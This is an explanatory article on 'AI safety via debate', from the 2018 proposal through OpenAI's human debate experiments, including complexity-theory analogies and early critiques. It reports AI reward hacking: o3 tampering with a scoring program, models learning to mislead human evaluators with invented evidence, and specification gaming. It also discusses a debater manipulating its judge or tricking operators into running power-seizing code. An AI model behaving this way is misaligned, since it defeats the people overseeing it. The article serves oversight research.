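# AI safety via debate: from one team's 2018 proposal to independent research groups

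## The oversight problem and the terms of the debate game

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. The judge picks a winner, and the developers train both systems on the verdict. If the method works, the systems learn to give true answers because true answers are easier to defend. The proposal responds to a weakness in the usual way of training AI systems, which relies on someone's judgment of their output.

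### Training on somebody's opinion

Most current language models are trained partly with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. A short program can calculate the reward for a game of Go or an arithmetic problem, but no program can do so reliably for advice or a summary of a long document, so developers rely on judgement for those.

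In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed how to train a system using only a little human judgement. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the system trains against the predictions, so the person doesn't have to judge everything it does. About 900 picks, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Researchers now call the technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The same announcement described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. Because the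 researchers noticed this, they could fix it by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

Developers also use AI models as judges, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that they and their Google DeepMind colleagues expect this practice to grow, with each generation of models supplying the rewards for the next. One reason is that a single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than people can read at the speed needed for training. Another is that automatic tests cannot measure many of the qualities developers want, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code.

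Any judge rewards what looks right, which may differ from what is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small language model to answer questions about stories and argue for its answers, then gave human evaluators three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers, from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it in one version of the experiment. The model had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence and make consistent but untrue arguments.

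In a parallel experiment on programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing only the two simplest tests of each problem, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. One could object that such a shallow reward was bound to produce shallow code, but they reply that the evaluators also relied on a handful of simple tests, and that the reward agreed with human ratings almost as well as the humans agreed with one another. Three minutes is also very little time for a story of about 5,000 tokens, but the limit is a proxy for a supervisor who lacks the ability to judge the work, and more time would not necessarily help that supervisor.

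A model is reward hacking when it earns a high training score without doing the task well. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for similar behaviour, which they call specification gaming, in finished models. In one of their eight test settings, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the sign of gaming is that angry customers receive the link less often than friendly ones. Every frontier model they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

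Some of these exploits are crude. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes how OpenAI's o3 tampered with a scoring program so that it always returned full marks. Anyone who reads the transcript can see what happened. METR expects that wherever a judge supplies the reward, models will similarly learn to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wanted. Exploiting a judge's weaknesses to win the verdict is called judge hacking, and it is harder to spot because the evidence of success is the judge's approval.

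In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed reward hacking in a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. They trained it on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge, and used the correct answers only for measurement. When a single model trained on the judge's approval, its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers peaked and then fell. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak. But developers need a judge for tasks that have no answer key, and there they would not know when the peak had passed.

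Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check directly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) require that the supervision stay reliable even after models reach and pass human level. To study this with the models of 2022, they used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the lay participants but less capable than experts. The lay participants try to get correct answers with the model's help but without the experts'. The researchers then check those answers with the experts or against an answer key.

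### Two advisers and an unread report

Suppose a town councillor has one evening to decide whether a 400-page engineering report supports keeping an old bridge open. An adviser who has read it says that it does, but she can't tell whether he is right or just articulate. She brings in a second adviser, who has also read the report and is paid only if the councillor sides against the first. The second adviser points to page 212, where the engineers assumed that no lorry weighs more than 20 tonnes. The first replies that they repeated the calculation for heavier lorries on page 230. The councillor now has two pages to read, and each adviser knows that the other will point out any false statement. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the proposal, compares this setup to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

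The arrangement relies on an answer being easier to attack than to check. The councillor would have to check every step of a long argument to confirm that it is sound, but she needs only one bad step to reject it, and the opposing adviser has every reason to find that step for her. Irving and colleagues state the assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. It fails if the judge cannot recognise a flaw when somebody points it out. It is also shaky where a conclusion depends on many small pieces of evidence, because there may be no single decisive passage, like the one on page 212, for an adviser to point to.

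In the field's terms, the advisers are debaters and the councillor is the judge. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, ask their AI judge for a verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour one debater, it earns 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. (Strictly, this is a constant-sum game, since the two rewards add up to 1, but the incentives are the same.) The debaters are deliberately set against each other because, if both could benefit from the same outcome, they could agree on a lie and the judge would have no one to expose it.

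Debate normally uses self-play, in which a model trains by competing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go and chess this way. The opponent is always about as strong as the model, so neither side can win merely by being cleverer, and the opponent improves as the model does.

The developers hope to reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Irving and colleagues hope that in debate it is for both players to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training may not reach this equilibrium or stay there. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and then lose the skill of exposing lies because there are none to expose. Lying could then work again for a while.

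To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a condition without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert, the consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant to argue for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong answer the other half. Michael and colleagues present this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the evaluators cannot tell true from false and the model has learned only to sound truthful. Consultancy is a severe baseline because an ordinary model trained on feedback may be right much more than half of the time. Debate could therefore outperform consultancy without outperforming ordinary training. Kenton and colleagues instead compare debate with a single model that picks its own answer, which is closer to what developers do.

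### A sister method and some complexity theory

In the same year, two of debate's originators also worked on iterated amplification, another approach to scalable oversight, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). When a question is too hard for a person, such as what the main risks are in a hundred-page design, the person splits it into easier questions, gives those to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round, when the person can take on a harder question. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the person, so they did not learn whether people can split up real questions well enough. Debate does not require the person to split up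 the question, because the opposing debater chooses which point to attack. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

They also borrowed a way of describing how much a judge can supervise from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the demands on a computer grow as the problem gets bigger. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a list of names is in alphabetical order is in P. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one might take far longer. A very large sudoku is a familiar example, since a completed grid is easy to check. Nearly all specialists believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, but nobody has proved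 it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96% in November 2026.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out whether the first player can force a win in a game where two players take turns naming towns from a fixed list. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, nobody may repeat a name, and a player who gets stuck loses. A computer can try every possible game, erasing each before starting the next, which takes little memory but, for a long list, an enormous amount of time. There is no obvious short proof of the answer, because a winning plan must include a response to everything the other player might do. But two perfect players could settle the question by playing a single game, which anyone who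 can spell could referee.

Irving and colleagues draw roughly this analogy for debate: a judge who can only check a finished answer can solve problems in NP, while the same judge watching two perfect debaters can solve problems in PSPACE. The perfect debaters are an idealisation.

### A way to train models

In the 2018 proposal, the debate takes place during training, although many people picture two chatbots arguing in front of a user who decides whom to believe. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate. Irving and colleagues call alignment (making a system's behaviour fit human intentions) "a training-time problem", because it is hard to repair a system's incentives afterwards. OpenAI's announcement describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals".

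In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's version of debate, one debater proposes a solution and the other criticises it. At deployment, they keep only the first debater's opening answer. They liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. They would count the procedure as working even if the critic lies, provided that pressure from the critic makes the opening answer correct.

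This matters for reading the evidence. When researchers prompt existing models to argue and then count how often a judge picks the right side, they find out whether such arguments help that judge. They do not find out what happens to a model after thousands of rounds in which it gets rewarded for winning. A judge who copes well with untrained debaters could do badly against debaters that have had time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues make a similar distinction: prompting can approximate debate, but the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. (Other researchers use the word "debate" for several models discussing a question to improve the answer, which is a different practice.)

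Finding out whether the method works therefore takes experiments with people, expensive training runs and a fair amount of theory, which is more than one person could supply. But for much of its history, debate had one especially persistent advocate. Irving promoted it at OpenAI, then at DeepMind and then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that he left in 2026. Did other researchers take up the idea independently of him?

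## The 2018 proposal and its first experiment

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

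Some of the rules differ from those of ordinary debating. In court somebody has to defend the weaker case, but here the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. This rule is meant to avoid rewarding anyone for fooling the judge. A debater also needs to expose only one flaw to win, however many other points the opponent has made. The central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This means assuming that a false answer always contains such a flaw and that the opponent can show it to the judge within the limit.

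### The holiday question as a tree

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the opening answers would have chosen Bali without thinking about passports, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the express service. So the debate continues until one side resigns because it has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind.

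The debate could have gone differently at every turn, and the possible debates form a tree. This is a small part of it, with a second opening added to the paper's own:

- Alice opens with Alaska, and Bob answers Bali.
  - Alice says the passport will be late. Bob says the express service takes two weeks. Bob wins.
  - Alice changes her answer to Hawaii. Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.
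- Alice opens with Bali.
  - Bob says the passport will be late. Alice says the express service takes two weeks. Alice wins.

To find the best play, start at the ends and work back. Both lines that begin with Alaska end badly for Alice, so if she can see the whole tree she opens with Bali. (If Bob knows of somewhere better still, he names it, and she should have named it first.)

Perfect debaters, then, would never have the exchange about passports. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, made this point in May 2018 in an online discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues. He asked why Alice would raise the passport if she knew that Bob had a good reply, and he wanted to see what realistic debates would look like. Irving answered that he was dissatisfied too, and that anyone who worked out what good debates look like could probably use that knowledge to write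 better instructions for judges.

The full reason for an answer is the whole tree of possible arguments, which no judge could read. A single debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the branches most damaging to the other, so an answer that survives this path would probably have survived the others. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a beginner watching two professionals play Go. The beginner can't evaluate their moves, but can count the score at the end and infer who is probably better.

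### From one answer to PSPACE

To work out precisely how much a limited judge can supervise through debate, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a polynomial-time program, H, that returns true or false. If H answers the question q by itself, it can solve the problems in P. They liken this to supervised learning, in which a model copies answers that people supply.

If one debater proposes an answer x, H only has to check it. The debater can succeed whenever there is an x that H accepts. This condition, written ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists", defines the class NP. It corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning, where people reward work that they could not have done but can recognise as good.

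With an opponent, Alice chooses x, then Bob sees it and chooses a reply y. Alice can be sure of winning only if she has an x that H accepts for every possible y. This condition is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Each further turn by Alice adds another ∃, and each further turn by Bob adds another ∀. A fixed number of turns gives a class in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP.

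A formula with three variables shows how this works. Each variable can be 0 or 1:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y ≠ z)

Alice sets x, Bob sets y, and Alice sets z. She wins if y and z differ and at least one of x and y is 1.

| Alice's x | Bob's y | Can Alice still win by choosing z? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No, because x and y are both 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes, with z = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes, with z = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes, with z = 0 |

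Alice can win by opening with 1, whatever Bob does, so the formula is true. If she opens with 0, Bob plays 0 and wins. Only three of the eight ways of filling in the variables favour her, so random play would favour Bob, but perfect play always gives the correct verdict. The order of the turns also matters, because if Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could copy her choice and win.

The judge only has to insert three values and check two conditions. With 100 variables, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to fill them in, but a game takes 100 moves and the judge checks only one set of values.

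When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, such games cover all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues rely on a textbook theorem for this, but one of their examples, counting primes, shows why. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her say how many lie in each half of the range. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and she has to split that range too. After at most seven splits she is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 times 13.

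The same halving works for any calculation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so it either finishes within about 2ᵐ steps or repeats itself forever. Alice states the final result and the computer's state halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. Each round consists of a "there exists" (Alice's midpoint) and a "for all" (Bob's choice of half), and after about m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With 1,000 bits, about 1,000 rounds could settle a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can try every possible debate one at a time, as in the game with the names of towns.

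Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy, and it depends on strong assumptions. Above all, the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know the number of primes and Bob has to know which half she got wrong, and neither calculation is feasible for large ranges. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later offered a version in which the honest side can win with limited computing time. Real debaters may also face an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither side can locate the flaw. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to that problem among the pieces still missing.

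The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, and the halving method works only for calculations without chance events. If Alice can choose the random noise in a simulated economy, for example, she can make every step plausible and still reach a very improbable result, leaving Bob no false step to point to. The team left open how debaters should handle such cases.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

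Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures. The debaters argued over which digit appears in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They could see the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, could see only six pixels, or four in a harder version. The judge had learned to guess digits from the same number of non-black pixels picked at random. It guessed correctly 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% with four.

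One debater argued for the correct digit, and the other had to declare a wrong digit in advance and argue for that. They took turns uncovering one non-black pixel at a time, and the debater whose digit then got the higher score from the judge won. For each image, the experimenters tried all nine possible lies and counted a win for the honest debater only if every lie failed. They also ran a version in which the liar did not have to declare a digit and won if the judge named any wrong one.

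| Pixels shown | Correct with random pixels | Honest side wins, lie not declared | Honest side wins, lie declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The improvement from 59.4% to 88.9% is the paper's headline result, but about half of it came from making the liar commit to one digit. With four pixels, the commitment contributed more than twice as much as the contest. Irving and colleagues see this as support for the theory, since declaring a claim in advance leaves the other side fewer arguments to answer. If the liar commits to an 8, for example, the honest debater only has to choose pixels that show the image isn't an 8.

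Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9, probably because the rules let debaters uncover only non-black pixels. The best way to show that a 5 isn't an 8 would be to uncover a black spot where an 8 has a stroke, and the honest debater couldn't do that.

Both debaters were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge as they did so. The experiment therefore tested what nearly perfect players would do against this particular judge. The result suggests that truthful evidence selected by two opposing sides can be much more informative than random evidence. The experiment did not test whether a model trained on verdicts would become honest, because the experimenters decided which debater would be honest.

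Moving to debates in language with human judges is a larger step still. Debaters can make false statements in language, whereas the pixels in the experiment could mislead the judge but couldn't be false. The judge also didn't have to follow an argument, and it was weak only in that it lacked information. The experimenters said they had replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". A few well-chosen facts can make up for missing information, but they may not help a judge who can't understand the subject.

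To bring in people and language, the team built a website for a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two debaters see the photograph, but the judge does not. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, but each can reveal only one pixel. In the paper's example, Alice truthfully points out the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave some green above or below the rectangle, and they go on until they disagree about a pixel that she can reveal. One pixel is usually enough, because if Alice misstates a colour, Bob can use his pixel to expose her, and if he doesn't, he has in effect conceded.

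The honest player usually won, but these were informal games at OpenAI, and the team published no tally. Irving and colleagues wrote in their announcement that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly. A capable AI system might not find this hard, so the honest player could lose some of its advantage when the debaters are AIs.

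### The originators' own doubts

The paper devotes more space to reasons for worry than to the experiment, and many of those reasons concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias, and a single debate might not overcome it. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, selecting or training better ones, or at least finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably.

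"AI safety via debate" also discusses whether a judge can settle a dispute in terms that she doesn't understand. Alice and Bob might debate a mathematical proof of several thousand pages. Alice claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one small inference, full of words that mean nothing to the judge. She might still see that the conclusion follows from statements that both sides accept, much as one can follow a syllogism about imaginary animals. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do this reliably when one side is trying to deceive them. The team would accept a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but they consider a successful lie potentially disastrous.

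In a March 2019 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described taking the honest side in a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. The judge, who came from outside the field, misunderstood how he had framed the question and hardly spoke, so nobody corrected the mistake, and Irving found his side much harder to argue. He concluded that judges should probably take part more actively. But the more the debaters know about a judge's thinking, the more easily they can exploit her biases.

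Perfect play may lead to honesty, but real systems will only approximate perfect play, and Irving and colleagues also admit that they have no solid argument about how such systems would behave. Debate might require more computing power than simply learning to answer, in which case developers might prefer a less safe method that needs less. It is also awkward for simple statistics. To defend a claim about the average height of all people, a debater would have to divide the world's population repeatedly until the dispute concerned one person, when it would be more sensible to measure a random sample.

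Training a powerful system to be convincing is also dangerous, because a sufficiently capable debater might manipulate the judge into doing something harmful. The team thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so it proposed keeping statements short and letting the other debater expose the attempt. It considered rewarding both sides for honesty, but nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

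### One path or the whole tree

The idea for debate came from iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for copies of the model. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving recalled worrying that amplification would be inefficient. He had imagined training one module to explain an AI system's answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on without end. Then DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed how well machines could learn a zero-sum game with the help of search. Irving realised that the endless chain would become a zero-sum game if each module looked for flaws in the previous one's output.

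The idea had more than one source, though. In the forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano wrote that in 2015 he had already seen an advantage in debate. A debater trying to win could steer towards an error that lay so deep in amplification's tree of questions that training never came across it.

In theory, debate and amplification are about equally powerful, because PSPACE has two equivalent definitions. It is the class of problems that a game of polynomial length can decide, as in debate, and also the class of problems that can be solved by splitting them into subproblems to a polynomial depth, as in amplification. A debate is like a single path through amplification's tree of subproblems. If an answer rests on several smaller answers, the opponent picks the one most likely to be false, and the two sides argue about that.

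In practice, Irving and colleagues expect debates to be shorter. Suppose the traveller has a list of 1,000 destinations and can compare any two. Amplification would have to split the list in half about ten times. Debate needs two moves, since Alice names a place and Bob names a better one if it exists. The opponent can also raise a question a person would never think to ask. Irving's example in the interview is a group assessing a job application without noticing that the applicant's name is influencing them. The group could split the task into any number of smaller questions and still miss the problem, whereas an opponent could point it out.

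These advantages disappear if the debaters are too weak. Irving imagined a world with exactly one black swan. A debater who says there are none will win unless the opponent can find it. A short debate can replace a long search only because it assumes that somebody has already done the searching. The team also noted that amplification could gain some of debate's advantages by training the part that asks the questions to look for inconsistencies, so they saw the two methods less as rivals than as approaches that could borrow features from each other.

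### First replies from outside OpenAI

Wei Dai liked the proposal's originality and the complexity analogy, but he doubted that the safeguards would work together. In the discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, he pointed out that short statements and few rounds would favour answers that are easy to defend briefly. Two systems competing to write software, for instance, might concentrate on speed and size because they couldn't explain in a few sentences why a design was good. Irving replied that this could also be called a preference for answers "that we can be confident of". Either description could be correct, and he thought the important question was whether the resulting answer would be misleading or just less precise.

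Wei Dai's objection about uncertain evidence is harder to answer. If Alice's case rests on many weak points, she will be overconfident about some of them, however carefully she states her confidence in each. Bob can spend his time on only half of the points and attack the one where she has overstated her confidence most. Honest cases that depend on many weak arguments would therefore be at a disadvantage. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this, but did not specify one.

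Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that Bob would recognise an attempt to manipulate the judge and explain it before it took effect. Christiano replied that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack", and that the paper's wording was a compromise, though not far from his own view. *The “AI Debate” Debate*, a forum post of July 2020, made this its main objection, arguing that the game rewards a debater for deceiving the operator into running harmful code, which could seize power worldwide and then declare that debater the winner. A better argument from the opponent would not help once the code had run.

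*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), written at the University of Oxford and the Czech Technical University, was the first detailed theoretical analysis of debate from outside OpenAI. Kovařík and Carey regard a debate as promoting the truth if debaters who play as well as possible always end up with the true answer. To study when this happens, they use a simplified debate similar to the digit experiment. The world is a long list of features, each argument truthfully reveals one of them, and each debater has N turns. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on every feature it sees, but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. A debater does well if its answer is close to the judge's final belief.

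If the answer depends on no more than N features, an honest debater can reveal all of them unaided, so the debate reaches the right result. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe several ways this can happen. If the question is, for example, "Are all 50 of these statements true?" and they are, the honest debater has to reveal all 50, while the opponent can spend every turn on something irrelevant. If the question is whether the number of true statements is odd or even, the judge learns nothing about the answer until the last statement is revealed. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an apparent problem that takes the opponent one or more turns to explain away.

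They find more favourable results when each piece of evidence bears on the question independently. Both sides then play their strongest evidence, it no longer matters who speaks first, and one can sometimes tell early that the losing side can't recover. But the final verdict can still be badly wrong. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Twelve weak pieces of evidence each double the odds that a claim is true, and three strong ones each divide the odds by eight. Together, all the evidence puts the odds at 8 to 1 in favour of the claim. But if each side has only three turns, the judge hears three weak pieces for the claim and all three strong ones against it, and ends up at 64 to 1 against. Both debaters have told the truth, and the judge has weighed what she heard correctly. This is close to Wei Dai's worry about weak arguments, except that here the time limit causes the error and Bob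 doesn't need to find an overstatement.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Developers could run this check without knowing the correct answers. In their model, the worst-case error is at least half the difference that the order can make to the judge's final belief. The digit experiment fits this pattern. With six pixels and no declared lie, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. When the liar had to declare a digit, the honest debater won 87.4% and 90.4% of the time, so the order mattered less in the version that favoured the truth more.

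Debaters in the model can reveal features, but they can't make a general claim and then have to defend it, which the 2018 proposal depends on. In the question about 50 statements, an honest debater in the original game would claim that all of them are true, and the opponent would have to name a false one or lose. Kovařík and Carey recognise this and consider such claims an especially promising extension. Their difficult cases therefore don't refute the proposal, but they show how much it depends on the judge holding debaters to what they have said, and on the opponent being able to find the false statement when there is one.

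## Human debaters at OpenAI and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2019–2020

The judge in the digit experiment was a neural network, so the experiment could not show whether people can judge an argument about something they don't understand. Language models in 2019 couldn't hold a real debate in words, so the OpenAI team decided to use people for every role, with two playing the AI debaters and a third judging them. Researchers who study how people use computers had long run similar "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays a program that nobody has built yet.

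Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, set out the plan in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Most safety researchers came from machine learning and had little experience running experiments on people, so the paper was largely a call for help. Irving and Askell expected the results to stay useful even if debate fell out of favor, because the algorithms might change but humans would not.

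### The search for better judges

Irving and Askell thought that debate would magnify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A biased judge who gives up the bias when somebody points it out would do better with debaters than alone. But if the judge enjoys having the bias confirmed, the debaters would learn to confirm it. They guessed that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below. In *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk given that April, Irving (2019) placed people close to the threshold but called the whole idea mostly an educated guess.

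If people are that close, a small improvement in judging could matter a lot. The precedent was Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. He found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year, and brief training improved other people's forecasts too. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell said she hoped researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. She and Irving wanted social scientists to find out how well untrained people judge, whether one can recognise good judges without knowing the right answers, and whether someone who judges physics debates well would also judge legal ones well.

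Suitable questions are hard to find. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must find a false one plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge still needs a few facts to check. An honest debater can also win because the opponent lies badly. The game with photographs had shown that human liars are slow, and experts may also be unpractised at lying because they spend their careers explaining what they believe. Irving and Askell worried mainly about errors like this, which make debate look safer than it is.

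Irving and Askell had already tried a few debates about theoretical computer science, with colleagues as the experts. One was spoiled when a judge who hardly spoke misunderstood something, so they invited the judge of a second debate to ask questions at any point. Everyone who judged that one picked the honest side. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they wrote that they were starting this research in earnest and hiring full-time social scientists.

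### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, to run the experiments. She worked on them in the second half of 2019 with Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. They reported the work in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020).

The debaters were people who had thought hard about physics, and the judges knew little about it. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need almost no mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same. The team looked for puzzles that clever judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They had trouble with one about a slinky because none of the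 debaters could explain why it behaved as it did in videos.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their verdicts with guesses people made before reading anything, and with verdicts based on a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The single-explanation condition was much like consultancy in later experiments. The workers tended to rush, but better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, didn't reliably find the right answer either.

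Barnes and colleagues then replaced the statistical comparison with a stricter goal, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They reasoned that if honesty has the built-in advantage the theory predicts, that advantage should be visible without a large sample. They ran debates, looked for the ways dishonest debaters won, changed the rules and started again. Neither this write-up nor the one that followed gives a success rate, so the main evidence is the flaws the team found.

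### Patching the rules

The most obvious flaw was that a dishonest debater could evade an awkward question by ignoring it or pretending not to understand it. When asked whether ice of uneven density would change the answer, one dishonest debater asked for an explanation of "the density varying" and then put a new question to the opponent. Dishonest debaters also tended to control how the judge looked at the problem, leaving the honest side to point out flaws in a misleading framework.

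The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters make their case at the same time, in two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. They choose one disputed objection as the only subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the debate. The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater proven to have lied even once loses.

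Several true claims can still create a false impression, so the debaters can also argue about whether the claims together support the answer.

Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, and the tub overflows. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase guarantees an overflow only if it means the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest one struggled to explain the switch in so little space.

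Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there would be far too many. As she told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano mentioned the problem to their colleague Chelsea Voss, who suggested putting the question to an earlier version of the debater. This idea became cross-examination. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant by "the iceberg". The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't pick the meaning that suits the step under attack. The honest debater can ask the copy several times. If the answers agree, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false, and if they conflict, it shows the judge the contradiction.

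The human debaters couldn't be copied, so they had to imitate the rule. When a debater got an unexpected answer, both could go back to the original statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. The team later proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

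With perfect debaters, cross-examination extends what a judge can supervise from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Those solutions can be exponentially long. Cross-examination also seemed to help in several of the physics debates.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), describe some later fixes to the debate rules. A liar who could sometimes choose the next topic might keep returning to the same irrelevant point, so that the debate never ended. They therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the error is will regain those points by exposing it, whereas a liar with no error to expose keeps losing points.

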